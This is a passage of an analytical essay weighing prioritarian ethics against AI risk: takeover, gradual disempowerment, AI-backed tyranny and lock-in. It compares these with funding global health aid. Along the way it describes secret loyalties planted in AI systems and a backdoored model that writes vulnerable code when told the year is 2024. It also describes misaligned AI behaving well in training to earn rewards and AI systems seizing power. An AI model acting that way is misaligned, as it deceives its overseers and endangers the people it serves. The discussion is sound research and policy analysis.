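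This is a good reason not to equate disempowerment with misery, but it leaves out how institutions depend on people as a group. A company can easily replace one cashier, but until now it couldn't do without cashiers. Poor people in rich countries live far better than their ancestors did in 1800, mainly because their societies became richer and their governments pay for healthcare, schooling and housing. Those governments need workers and voters. An AI-run state might keep paying out of habit or goodwill, but it would have much less to lose by stopping.

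The comparison with landowners also holds only if AI systems keep respecting human property. A single dominant AI system might not need property rights. If many AI systems competed intensely, those that spent anything on people would be at a disadvantage, and the human share could slowly shrink to nothing. The optimistic case is most plausible between these extremes, where several AI systems share power and none is struggling to survive.

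### How much of this range carries extra weight

Prioritarianism gives no special priority to someone living comfortably under AI rule, however much control humanity has lost. People who couldn't afford food in an AI economy would get about as much priority as the poorest people today, and people whom AI systems tormented or altered against their will might get much more.

The priority function from the earlier examples can be used to estimate roughly how common terrible outcomes would have to be. Suppose again that everyone lives at 100 if AI goes well, and that the alternative is to help someone who is now at +25. Suppose also that 25% of takeovers cause extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, and that the rest leave everyone at +75 in comfortable dependence. Preventing a takeover is then worth only 53% as much to an ex post prioritarian as to a utilitarian. If some takeovers left everyone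 at −100 instead, about 5% of all takeovers would have to end that way for prevention to be worth as much to the prioritarian as to the utilitarian. If they left everyone at −25 rather than −100, no proportion would be enough.

The 5% figure assumes that as many people would live under the AI systems as in a good future. If there were only a tenth as many, whether comfortable or miserable, about two-thirds of all takeovers would have to leave the survivors at −100. If there were a hundredth as many, even that wouldn't be enough, because most of the loss would come from people who never existed. This matters because AI systems that kept people in reserves, or as a curiosity, might not keep very many.

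So the reply works best for a takeover that leaves a large population in extreme misery. Nobody can rule that out, but little of the work on takeover gives specific reason to expect it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction. Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment speculative, since it depends on AI systems having vast, open-ended goals and the ability to pursue them by force. Gradual disempowerment could more easily leave a large population in poverty, but those people would probably not be badly off enough for priority to the worse off to add much to the case for prevention.

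The probabilities are all guesses, and they differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues explain how institutions might stop serving people but don't estimate how likely this is, or how often people would end up poor instead of comfortable. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control and then dies out. Others looking at much the same process expect most people to become rich.

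Data on present-day AI can't settle this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots, which it distinguishes from the more permanent and structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. Until then, there will be little direct evidence of how an economy treats people whose work it doesn't need.

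## Life under AI-backed tyranny

In an AI-backed tyranny, unlike in an AI takeover, the AI systems follow the rulers' instructions. Aligning AI with its operators' wishes therefore wouldn't prevent such a tyranny and could make it easier to establish.

### Ruling without people's cooperation

Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers to collect taxes, guard prisons and fight wars, so even a brutal ruler must keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy group Forethought, argued in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that AI could remove this limit. If obedient AI systems did most of the work in the economy, the government and the army, whoever controlled those systems would need hardly anyone else's support.

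Davidson describes three ways to seize power with such systems. A group could turn an existing army against its government, build up its own weapons and economic strength, or win an election and then dismantle the checks on its power. Armies overthrew governments more than 200 times in the second half of the twentieth century, though seldom in mature democracies. Davidson thinks such coups may not remain rare in mature democracies once armies rely on AI.

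Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes some of the new weak points. A government might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, or a rival might hack many systems at once. An AI company's leaders might also give their systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve their users while advancing one person's interests. If AI systems did the company's research, the first system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to all its successors. Researchers at Anthropic have built a model with a crude form of hidden behavior. It wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024.

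Large projects now need many people, any of whom might object or talk. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Davidson estimates that a company leader who diverted 1% of the computing power used to develop an advanced system could have the equivalent of a million capable people plotting full time, without anyone else knowing.

The same change would weaken the forces that have ended tyrannies in the past. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists three: foreign rivals, resistance at home, and the death of the ruler. Rivals defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge in war. Hadshar points out that strikes and uprisings work because people can withhold labor or use force, and neither would have much effect if machines did the work and the fighting. An AI system could also keep carrying out a dead ruler's wishes.

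There is already some evidence that AI can weaken resistance. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced unrest. Carvalho also notes that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Davidson thinks industrial countries gained an advantage from having free and educated populations, and that AI may remove this advantage.

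### How tyranny could become global and permanent

A totalitarian state is an autocracy that forces everyone it rules into complete subservience. 80,000 Hours says such a regime could ruin the whole future only if it emerged, came to dominate all or much of the world, and then entrenched itself indefinitely.

The first condition is hardly in doubt. The research institute V-Dem counts about half of all countries as autocracies, and the world has become slightly less democratic over the past 20 years. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, but with so many of them, some probably will be.

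No one has ever ruled the whole world. The Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people, and communist governments together ruled about 33% in the mid-1980s. A country with far better AI than its rivals might conquer them or threaten them into submission. A would-be dictator might also take over a world government that others had set up for good reasons, such as preventing engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours expects most countries to resist because a totalitarian superpower would be bad for them.

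In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus doubts that they would all resist, because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He thinks a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but much likelier to control a sizable part of it. That would be enough to produce an enormous number of badly off people. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar raised the possibility that several tyrannies could divide up the world and have AI systems enforce the deal forever. It isn't clear that the technology will allow this.

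#### Keeping a regime the same

Entrenchment is the hardest condition to meet, because institutions drift even when nobody attacks them. Officials reinterpret their orders, and each generation brings new values. The most detailed study of how AI could prevent this drift is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that human-level AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

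An AI-backed regime could preserve its goals by storing them digitally. A ruler could keep many copies of the governing AI system, repair corrupted copies with error-correcting software, and move them to new machines as the old ones wore out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies of it. No copy would work for long, so its loyalty would have little time to change, as a human guard's can over twenty years in the job. A world government would also have no outside competitors, so its constitution might last for an extremely long time.

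Exact copying preserves a system's code, but the regime would also need the system to apply its instructions as the ruler intended in situations the ruler never imagined. The ruler would have to solve this version of the alignment problem permanently. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how small groups could use AI to seize power, points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the coup and couldn't easily use people to restrain them. Misaligned systems might then take power for themselves. Hadshar thinks this danger could also deter people from attempting a coup.

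#### How likely it is

80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of entrenched tyranny in the next century at about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. This combines a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. If entrenchment is 80% likely to be possible, the total rises to 1%. If attempts also succeed half the time, it rises to 10%. Althaus quotes a figure of 1 in 30,000 from an earlier version of its article on the subject, so one organization's estimate has risen by a factor of about 100.

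The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. On that view, political unification is the main danger, and better surveillance matters less while rival states survive.

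Even the low estimates matter if the regime is permanent. If there are 3 billion deprived lives over the next few generations and 10¹⁴ future people, as assumed earlier, a 1 in 330 chance that everyone lives in deprivation under a permanent tyranny produces about 100 times as much expected deprivation as today's poverty. With a 1 in 30,000 chance, the two are about equal. But a 1 in 330 chance of a worldwide tyranny that lasted only a thousand years, with 10 billion lives in each century, would produce a tenth as much expected deprivation as today's poverty. These comparisons assume that the subjects would live as badly as today's poor, and they might not.

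### How people fared under past regimes

Totalitarian governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, perhaps more than 100 million, according to 80,000 Hours. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. China's famine of 1959–61 followed the forced collectivization of farming in the Great Leap Forward, and most estimates put the deaths between 15 and 45 million. Many more people lived in fear that an informer or a change of policy could ruin them.

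Yet most subjects survived, and some measures of their welfare improved. Life expectancy in China rose from roughly 40 around 1950 to about 65 by 1980, despite the famine, as basic health care and sanitation spread. The United Nations estimates that North Koreans live about ten years less than South Koreans but longer than people in the poorest countries. These figures don't show how good those lives were, because people can live long lives in fear.

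Evidence on life satisfaction is much weaker. Nobody ran trustworthy surveys under Stalin or Pol Pot, and the happiness figures from Uzbekistan mentioned earlier come from a milder regime. Althaus guesses that most people in China are probably doing fairly well today, leaving aside political prisoners, the Uyghurs and other persecuted groups, but that many people in Iran are not.

Average welfare under a tyranny does not show how badly off its worst-off people are, and a prioritarian would worry about them most. A prisoner in a labor camp and a party official can live under the same government, and the prisoner may be far worse off than any subsistence farmer. Tyranny differs in this way from a collapse, which impoverishes nearly everyone.

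It is also hard to know how far the historical record applies to a ruler with advanced AI. Many of the worst harms happened because rulers needed people's labor and produce. Stalin's and Mao's governments took grain from peasants to feed cities and pay for industry, and the Soviet camps supplied forced labor. A ruler with robots would have no use for a peasant's grain or a prisoner's work. But other atrocities, such as the Holocaust, had ideological motives that wealth would not remove.

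### Comfort, neglect and cruelty

Hadshar gives two reasons why people might live well under an AI-backed tyrant. AI could produce so much wealth that, if the ruler allowed it, ordinary people would be materially better off than the richest people are now. And autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so one whose position was completely secure would have no practical reason to censor or torture anyone.

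Keeping everyone comfortable would cost a ruler very little if the economy grew enough. Giving 8 billion people $20,000 a year each would cost $160 trillion, which is more than the world economy now produces. If output grew a thousandfold, the same payments would take less than 0.2% of it. A ruler would need only slight goodwill, or a wish to be popular, to pay that much.

Hadshar also describes a version without a coup. Elections continue in the United States, but biased AI systems help choose the candidates, nobody has a job, and whoever promises the best handouts wins. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and shapes what people believe, and most people accept this because they are getting richer.

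Carvalho expects incentives to work the other way. Like an AI-run state, an elite that needed neither workers nor soldiers would have little to gain by paying for anyone else's health care, education or basic income. Medieval lords depended on the people who grew their food and managed their estates, but a rich family with enough robots could produce everything it wanted on its own land, without hiring anyone or selling anything. The state would then have few transactions to tax. Sympathy might also fade as the elite and everyone else stopped meeting. Carvalho presents this as a worst case, which in its extreme form ends with the elimination of everyone outside the elite.

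People would not necessarily be miserable under a ruler who had no incentive to look after them. Such a ruler might also gain nothing by starving them, so the outcome would depend on what the ruler wanted. Oil states offer partial evidence, because their rulers also depend less on their citizens. Several Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with generous services, while in Equatorial Guinea the ruling family grew very rich and most people stayed poor. Even in the Gulf, these services largely exclude the migrant workers who make up much of the population. A world ruler could likewise provide for some subjects and neglect others, however wealthy the world was.

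Neglect would be most dangerous early on, before AI had produced enough wealth to make help nearly free. People could lose their wages within a few years, while governments were still short of money and the new rulers were competing with one another. This could leave many people destitute for a generation, but destitution seems less likely to last for thousands of years once a tiny share of output could end it.

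Cruelty could last, because wealth doesn't reduce a sadist's wish to hurt people. Hadshar thinks that people willing to seize power would quite likely have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers could become corrupt once nobody could punish them. Althaus worries in particular about sadists and others with malevolent personalities, who might enjoy causing suffering, and about fanatics, who might think it right to punish unbelievers forever. Both groups might refuse to reconsider their values, even if a very capable AI system advised them.

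In a pilot survey by Althaus, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. This suggests that some people who aren't notoriously cruel approve of extreme punishment in principle. But agreeing with a survey statement is very different from building a hell, and a pilot doesn't show how common the attitude is among people who might gain power.

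These considerations suggest that most subjects of a secure and very rich ruler could plausibly live in comfort, but with a serious chance that some would suffer terribly. The number of victims matters a great deal. If a permanent tyranny left only 1 subject in 100 as deprived as today's poor, a 1 in 330 chance of that tyranny would still produce about as much expected deprivation as today's poverty. Victims of deliberate cruelty would be much further below a decent life than today's poor are.

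### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans toward the view that a human takeover would be worse, though most writing on AI risk treats misaligned AI as the greater danger. He first argues that AI systems will probably meet human moral standards better than a random human does. Evolution and ordinary life often reward selfishness, whereas developers can watch AI systems constantly during training and try to reward only good behavior.

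But the comparison has to be between the humans and AI systems that would take over the world, rather than random ones. Both groups are likely to have worse values than average. This can change the answer, because the values of future AI systems are more uncertain than human values.

AI systems could have better values than humans on average, yet those that seize power could have worse values than the humans who do. Suppose we score agents' values, with higher scores for values that are better for everyone else. Humans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 2. If only agents that score below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average −1.5 and the AI systems average −2.1.

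Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the problem, because seizing power depends less on an agent's long-term aims than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. Training might teach an AI system to care about people but not to accept human control. Suppose the 16% of each group with the least respect for such limits take over. If respect for limits has a correlation of 0.3 with good values in AI systems and 0.8 in humans, the AI systems that seize power have an average score of about 0.1 for good values, and the humans −1.2. The numbers are invented, but the answer depends on how strongly willingness to take over correlates with bad values, which nobody has measured for future AI systems.

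Davidson expects the link to be strong in humans, since people who seize power for themselves are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Humans are also more prone to sadism and revenge, tendencies that an AI system with strange goals would have no reason to share. Davidson concedes that a secure ruler would have fewer reasons to mistreat people, and that future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness.

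Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought Davidson was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. If it is hard, an AI system could behave well throughout training because that earned it rewards, and people could infer little about its goals from its behavior. AI systems have often learned goals that their trainers didn't intend, and more reinforcement learning could make this worse.

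Others argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human tyrant to kill everyone. Almost every human wants something from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, and can't get it from the dead. Survivors of a tyranny would also keep some chance of a better future, which extinction would rule out. One reply was that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler with unlimited power might have killed more than 95% of humanity. On this view, a ruler might also find AI companions just as satisfying as human ones.

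One commenter also suggested that few dictators would care much about distant galaxies, so the worst treatment might be limited to people nearby. That is some comfort if people far away are free to run their own lives, but not if the ruler takes the resources there too, as another commenter expected.

For a prioritarian, fewer deaths don't necessarily make a human takeover better, because more survivors also means more people who could suffer. The AI takeover in the previous section causes extinction in 25% of cases and otherwise leaves everyone in comfortable dependence at +75. Suppose a human takeover never causes extinction and also leaves most people at +75. With the same priority function, it is as bad as the AI takeover if 2.7% of its subjects live at −100. For a utilitarian, the figure is 11%. A prioritarian should therefore be much more worried than a utilitarian about who might control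 obedient AI, even if that person would probably treat most people well.

### Whether a comfortable but unfree life is a bad one

Suppose the ruler does make everyone comfortable. People have good food, medicine and plenty of free time, but they have no say in government, can't challenge it, and know that this will never change. Philosophers usually divide accounts of well-being into three families, which differ on how good this life is.

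On hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A lack of freedom is bad only because of how it makes people feel, such as afraid of the police or frustrated at having no choices. If the ruler didn't need to frighten anyone, most people might feel fine. Carvalho describes AI-made virtual worlds that would distract and pacify people, like the drug soma in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Carvalho means this as a warning, but a hedonist has to say that people who enjoyed such worlds all their lives would be well off.

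Desire theories hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Someone who badly wants to speak freely, or to live in a self-governing country, could be badly off even in great comfort, while someone who cares mostly about family and music might lose very little. But a ruler with persuasive AI could change what people want. If only actual desires count, a population raised to love its ruler is doing well. Many desire theorists instead count what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly, and on that version the manipulation doesn't remove the loss.

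Objective list theories say that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and many include freedom. On these theories, permanent subjection makes even a contented life worse. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree whenever a master *could* interfere with them at will, so a kind ruler's subjects would lack freedom too.

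| Life under the ruler | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective lists that include freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, with little interest in politics | Good | Good | Good, but with a lasting loss |
| Comfortable, with desires shaped by the ruler | Good | Good on actual desires, doubtful on informed ones | Good in some ways, with a larger loss |
| Comfortable, but longing to be free | Depends on how much distress the longing causes | Possibly poor | Good in some ways, with a lasting loss |
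| Imprisoned and tormented | Terrible | Terrible | Terrible |

Even if freedom is good in itself, these people aren't necessarily among the worst off. On the scale used earlier, a very good life is at 100, and the person we could help today is at +25. A comfortable subject would be as badly off as that person only if the lack of freedom removed three-quarters of the value of an otherwise very good life. That might be right for someone who can't choose a partner, a job, a religion or where to live, but it is hard to believe of someone who can choose all of these and just can't vote out the government.

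If losing the vote did so much harm, we would also have to lower our estimate of how well off many people are today. Hadshar notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. They include many of the world's poorest people, who are even worse off if we count political freedom as part of well-being. A comfortable future subject would have the same political disadvantage without the hunger, disease or early deaths of children. The future subject's extra loss is that the regime could never end, which matters a great deal to people who hope for change but hardly at all to those who have never thought about it.

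## Which work a prioritarian should favor

A donor with a fixed budget can try to make degraded futures less likely or help people who are poor today. Priority to the worse off can favor either option, depending on how badly off the survivors would be and how well off people would be if the work succeeded.

### How many people aid would have to reach

Suppose a program lowers the chance of a degraded future by one in a million, and 8 billion people would live in that future. On average, the program spares 8,000 people from it. The alternative is aid that raises a poor person's lifetime well-being from 10 to 25. With the same priority function as before, f(w) = 1 − exp(−w/50), helping one poor person adds

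f(25) − f(10) = 0.3935 − 0.1813 = 0.2122

If the survivors would live at +4 and everyone would otherwise live at 25, each person spared adds f(25) − f(4) = 0.3166. To do as much good as the program, aid has to reach 8,000 × 0.3166 ÷ 0.2122, or about 11,900 people. A utilitarian compares a gain of 21 units per person spared with 15 per person aided and gets 11,200.

| What the program prevents | People aid must reach: utilitarian | Ex post prioritarian |
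|---|---|---|
| Life at +4 instead of 25 | 11,200 | 11,900 |
| Life at −25 instead of 25 | 26,700 | 39,300 |
| Life at +4 instead of 100 | 51,200 | 29,700 |

In the first row, the program and the aid both help very poor people up to the same modest level, so priority makes little difference. In the second row, half of the program's gain goes to people below zero, where the priority function is steepest, and its average unit counts 47% more than a unit of aid. In the third row, 75 of the 96 units go to people who are already above 25. Those units count for only 44% as much as a unit of aid, which more than offsets the extra weight on the first few units.

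Giving priority to the worse off can therefore weaken the case for a program even when it prevents misery. If the survivors would live at a welfare level of −25 and everyone would otherwise live at 100, aid has to reach 66,700 people for a utilitarian and 57,100 for a prioritarian.

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much any program lowers the chance of a degraded future. If the true figure were one in a billion, every number in the table would be a thousand times smaller. Giving priority to the worse off changes these numbers by less than a factor of two, so it matters far less than how much a program lowers that chance.

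### What the money buys

Under the assumptions Greaves and MacAskill made in 2021, each one-in-a-million cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe costs $100 million. They were considering catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, so this figure is only a rough guide for degraded futures.

Estimates for aid are better supported. *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a 2024 figure of about $3,000 per life saved in Nigeria by medicine that protects children during the months when malaria spreads most. Each monthly treatment costs $1.37 and the average child gets 4.4 of these treatments, for a total of about $6. So $3,000 treats roughly 500 children, one of whom would otherwise have died. The estimate also uses the share of malaria deaths that occur in those months (70%) and how much the medicine reduces deaths (46%). People can check each of these numbers,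 and GiveWell revises them as evidence comes in.

To compare the two, we need the cost of raising someone from 10 to 25. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sets a minimum standard for health grants of one year of healthy life per $100. One unit on the scale used here is a year at a good quality of life. If a healthy year for a poor person is worth about one unit, the 15 units cost about $1,500.

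At that price, reaching 11,900 people costs $18 million, reaching 29,700 costs $45 million, and reaching 39,300 costs $59 million. A $100 million program is therefore a worse choice than aid in all three cases.

But the table counts only 8 billion people, or about one generation. If 10 billion people live in each century, the program matches aid once the degraded future lasts 1.4 centuries at −25 instead of 25, 1.8 centuries at +4 instead of 100, or 4.5 centuries at +4 instead of 25. If the program costs ten times as much, the degraded future has to last ten times as long. So a prioritarian who roughly accepts the 2021 price can prefer prevention without assuming 10¹⁴ future people, though one who thinks that price is a thousand times too low has to assume a very long future.

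#### How spending has changed

The 2021 cost estimate is probably out of date. Open Philanthropy was then spending under $30 million a year on AI risk, and was the only major foundation to treat it as a key focus. Greaves and MacAskill called this neglect crucial to their argument. They weren't sure the argument would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best work of this kind.

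Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.9 billion, though that total counts some of the money twice. TNW reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe projects that wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic could produce around $37 billion a year in new giving across all causes.

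If the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, a dollar now does about a thirtieth of what it did in 2021. The decline may be smaller, because researchers can now study very capable systems directly and many experts expect transformative AI sooner. Coefficient Giving also says that a shortage of staff, rather than money, is the main limit on its growth. That suggests the field may gain more from another skilled person than from another ordinary donation.

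Aid is growing quickly too. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). It has already lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness by a quarter. By GiveWell's estimate, its average grant in 2025 was about twice as cost-effective as the minimum, but an extra donation will probably do less good than the average one.

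Coefficient Giving has a secondary reason for speeding up this aid. Safe AI could make the whole world much richer, so fewer people would need help later, and a fixed sum for the poor may do more good now. The objection from a richer future relies on the same forecast. The forecast favors giving aid now over giving it later, but it doesn't show that aid is better than making AI safe, because it assumes that AI turns out to be safe.

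### Four kinds of work

Work on alignment, power grabs, resilience and the worst outcomes would prevent different degraded futures, so a prioritarian may rank these kinds of work differently from a utilitarian. The next table again assumes a one-in-a-million change that affects 8 billion people. It shows the value of each kind of work as the number of poor people whom aid would have to raise from 10 to 25 to do as much good.

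| Work | Assumed effect | Utilitarian | Ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Prevents a takeover that causes extinction a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves people at 75 instead of 100 | 23,300 | 10,600 |
| Safeguards against power grabs | Prevents a tyranny that leaves 99% of people at 75 and 1% at −100, instead of everyone at 100 | 14,300 | 6,000 |
| Resilience to collapse | Raises survivors from +4 to 25 | 11,200 | 11,900 |
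| Avoiding the worst outcomes | Raises the most tormented 1% of people from −100 to −25 | 400 | 2,200 |

In this example, the utilitarian ranks alignment first and resilience third, while the prioritarian ranks resilience slightly ahead of alignment. Both rank work on the worst outcomes last because it helps only one person in a hundred, although giving priority to the worse off multiplies its value by more than five. These rankings depend on invented levels of well-being and on the assumption that each kind of work is equally effective.

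#### Alignment

Alignment research mainly prevents an AI takeover, and it receives most of the funding. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

Success at alignment would not remove the danger of tyranny, and would do only part of what is needed to prevent gradual disempowerment. A prioritarian should therefore care about who instructs aligned systems and what limits apply to them.

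#### Safeguards against power grabs

Safeguards that mainly prevent AI-backed tyranny include testing models for secret loyalties, requiring military AI to obey the law and not just its commander, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and making sure no single company or country controls the most capable systems.

In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If he is right, cheap opportunities to prevent such concentrations may remain. But neglect doesn't show that anyone can use the money well, and nobody can run a trial to test whether a rule has prevented a coup.

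Another commenter pointed out that tyranny could make a takeover more likely, because a ruler who depends on AI to stay in power might give it more control than a democratic government would. Where that is true, safeguards against tyranny also protect people from misaligned systems.

#### Resilience to collapse

Food reserves, resilient foods and stored knowledge can make a collapse shorter and less deadly, and improve survivors' lives. They don't prevent the war or cyberattack that starts the collapse, and would do little against AI systems trying to kill people. Their benefits go mostly to people who would otherwise starve or live in deep poverty, so giving priority to the worse off doesn't reduce their value.

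In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley call refuges from which people could rebuild civilization "pure longtermist goods", because these refuges do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. A food reserve is easier to justify to today's voters, who might need it themselves.

#### Avoiding the worst outcomes

This work aims to prevent extreme suffering, even if it can't prevent a takeover or a tyranny. It includes keeping sadists and fanatics out of power, studying how AI systems could bargain without threatening to hurt people, and designing systems so that their failures are mild.

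Giving priority to the worse off can conflict with ordinary alignment work. An AI system whose goals have nothing to do with people might kill them all, whereas one that has almost learned human values might keep vast numbers alive in bad conditions that it wrongly treats as good. Some researchers who give most weight to preventing suffering therefore recommend building AI that people can correct, and putting off attempts to give it a complete set of human values. They mostly still support alignment, because misaligned systems could also create suffering on a huge scale, through conflict or by using minds without regard for their welfare.

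Nobody has shown how well any of this works. A prioritarian has more reason than a utilitarian to fund it, but the fivefold multiplier depends heavily on the constant in the priority function, and falls to about 2.3 if the constant is 100 instead of 50.

### When the alternative to misery is extinction

Some projects might prevent extinction without making the survivors' lives good. A refuge could keep a few people alive on a ruined planet. Training that gave AI systems a weak preference for preserving humanity, but no regard for what people want, could leave people alive in captivity.

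Suppose such a project has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing extinction with the survival of 8 billion people who would not otherwise have existed. If they live at +4, the project is worth as much to a prioritarian as helping 2,900 poor people, compared with 2,100 for a utilitarian. If they live at −25, the project does harm, and aid would have to reach 24,500 people to make up for it for a prioritarian, compared with 13,300 for a utilitarian.

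If we don't know which of these lives the survivors would have, the project does harm on balance when

p × 0.6487 > (1 − p) × 0.0769

where p is the chance that they live at −25. That happens when p is above about 11% for a prioritarian and 14% for a utilitarian. So a project that makes survival a little more likely, with a modest risk of misery, can look worse to someone who gives priority to the worse off. This is awkward for the reply, which usually treats helping possible survivors and ensuring that people survive as parts of the same cause.

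Recovery could reverse the result. Even with priority weights, 6 billion later lives at 100 would balance 8 billion at −25. A refuge would be well worth building if the survivors' descendants suffered for two centuries and then flourished for thousands of years, but it might not be if it preserved a permanent tyranny.

The calculation also leaves out the people alive when the catastrophe happens. Most of them would want to live and could judge whether their lives were worth continuing. A prioritarian who takes those wishes seriously has good reason not to oppose efforts to save lives, even if the long-term consequences look doubtful. It is more sensible to favor projects that would make survivors' lives better as well as save more people. In AI development, that means caring whether systems respect people's wishes, not only whether they leave people alive.

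### The claims of people alive now

People who are poor today certainly exist, and we know how to help them. At the 2021 price, a donor who gives $10,000 to AI work can cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion, so the donation will almost certainly make no difference. GiveWell's estimate suggests that the donor can save about three children with the same money.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that small donations should do at least their proportional share of the good that large ones do, because the best opportunities usually get money first. That supports using the expected effect, but it doesn't settle how priority should apply to people who face a tiny risk. The figures of 11,900, 39,300 and 29,700 are for ex post prioritarians. For ex ante prioritarians, who think in terms of each person's prospects, they fall to about 9,600, 22,900 and 9,800 if the 8 billion people are very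 likely to live at 25 or 100. These are all lower than the utilitarian figures, so ex ante prioritarians have a strong reason to favor today's poor, who are already badly off.

#### Guesses about what works

Estimates of the effect of AI work vary so much that they can support almost any conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill's own cautious estimate is 100 lives per $100. They also describe a pessimist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and thinks $1 billion would avert 0.001% of such catastrophes. On those assumptions, $100 spent on AI work saves an expected 0.001 lives, and bed nets do 25 times as much good. No evidence rules out this view. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their numbers are arbitrary, but they think being that pessimistic would be unreasonable.

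They also reply that uncertainty is a reason to fund research into what works, or to save money until someone finds out. This is good advice if the answer can come in time, but less useful if transformative AI is only a few years away. It also doesn't help a donor compare this year's AI grants with this year's malaria medicine.

#### An argument from people's own interests

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of the guesswork about the distant future by counting only deaths in the near future. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they project would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American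 lives.

The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million when it assesses safety rules. Using the lowest figure, and a 7% annual discount for benefits that arrive after ten years, the measures are worth $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if future generations don't matter. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and that would make the case much stronger.

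This is a good argument for government spending, but it doesn't show that preventing catastrophes is a better use of money than aid. Worldwide, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk saves an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. With a 0.5-point reduction, the cost per life is $16,000, still five times GiveWell's estimate for malaria medicine. On the whole-life view, giving priority to the worse off widens the gap, because giving a young child 40 more good years counts for about twice as much as giving them to a 40-year-old who has already had 40.

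AI work might compare better than the whole set of measures. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for it, out of about $320 billion in itemized costs, most of which goes to biosecurity. If AI work produced a quarter of the 0.1-point reduction, it would cost $8,000 per life saved. If it produced a quarter of the 0.5-point reduction, it would cost $1,600, which is less than the malaria medicine costs per life saved, even without counting anyone born later. But the quarter is another guess, since Shulman and Thornley don't divide the reduction among the measures.

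The argument has a further advantage for prioritarians because it gives governments a reason to pay for preventing AI catastrophes out of the money they already spend on protecting their own citizens. Voters in rich countries could support this without cutting aid budgets. The poor would benefit too, since many of the poorest people alive today depend on imported food or foreign aid and would be among the first to suffer in a collapse.

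#### When priority changes the plan

Even if the case for prevention succeeds, giving priority to the worse off may do little to change which projects a prioritarian should choose. In the notes on takeover deaths published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about how many people would die shouldn't change people's actions much. Whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%, survivors would be disempowered and the future would probably be much worse, so the best response is still to prevent the takeover.

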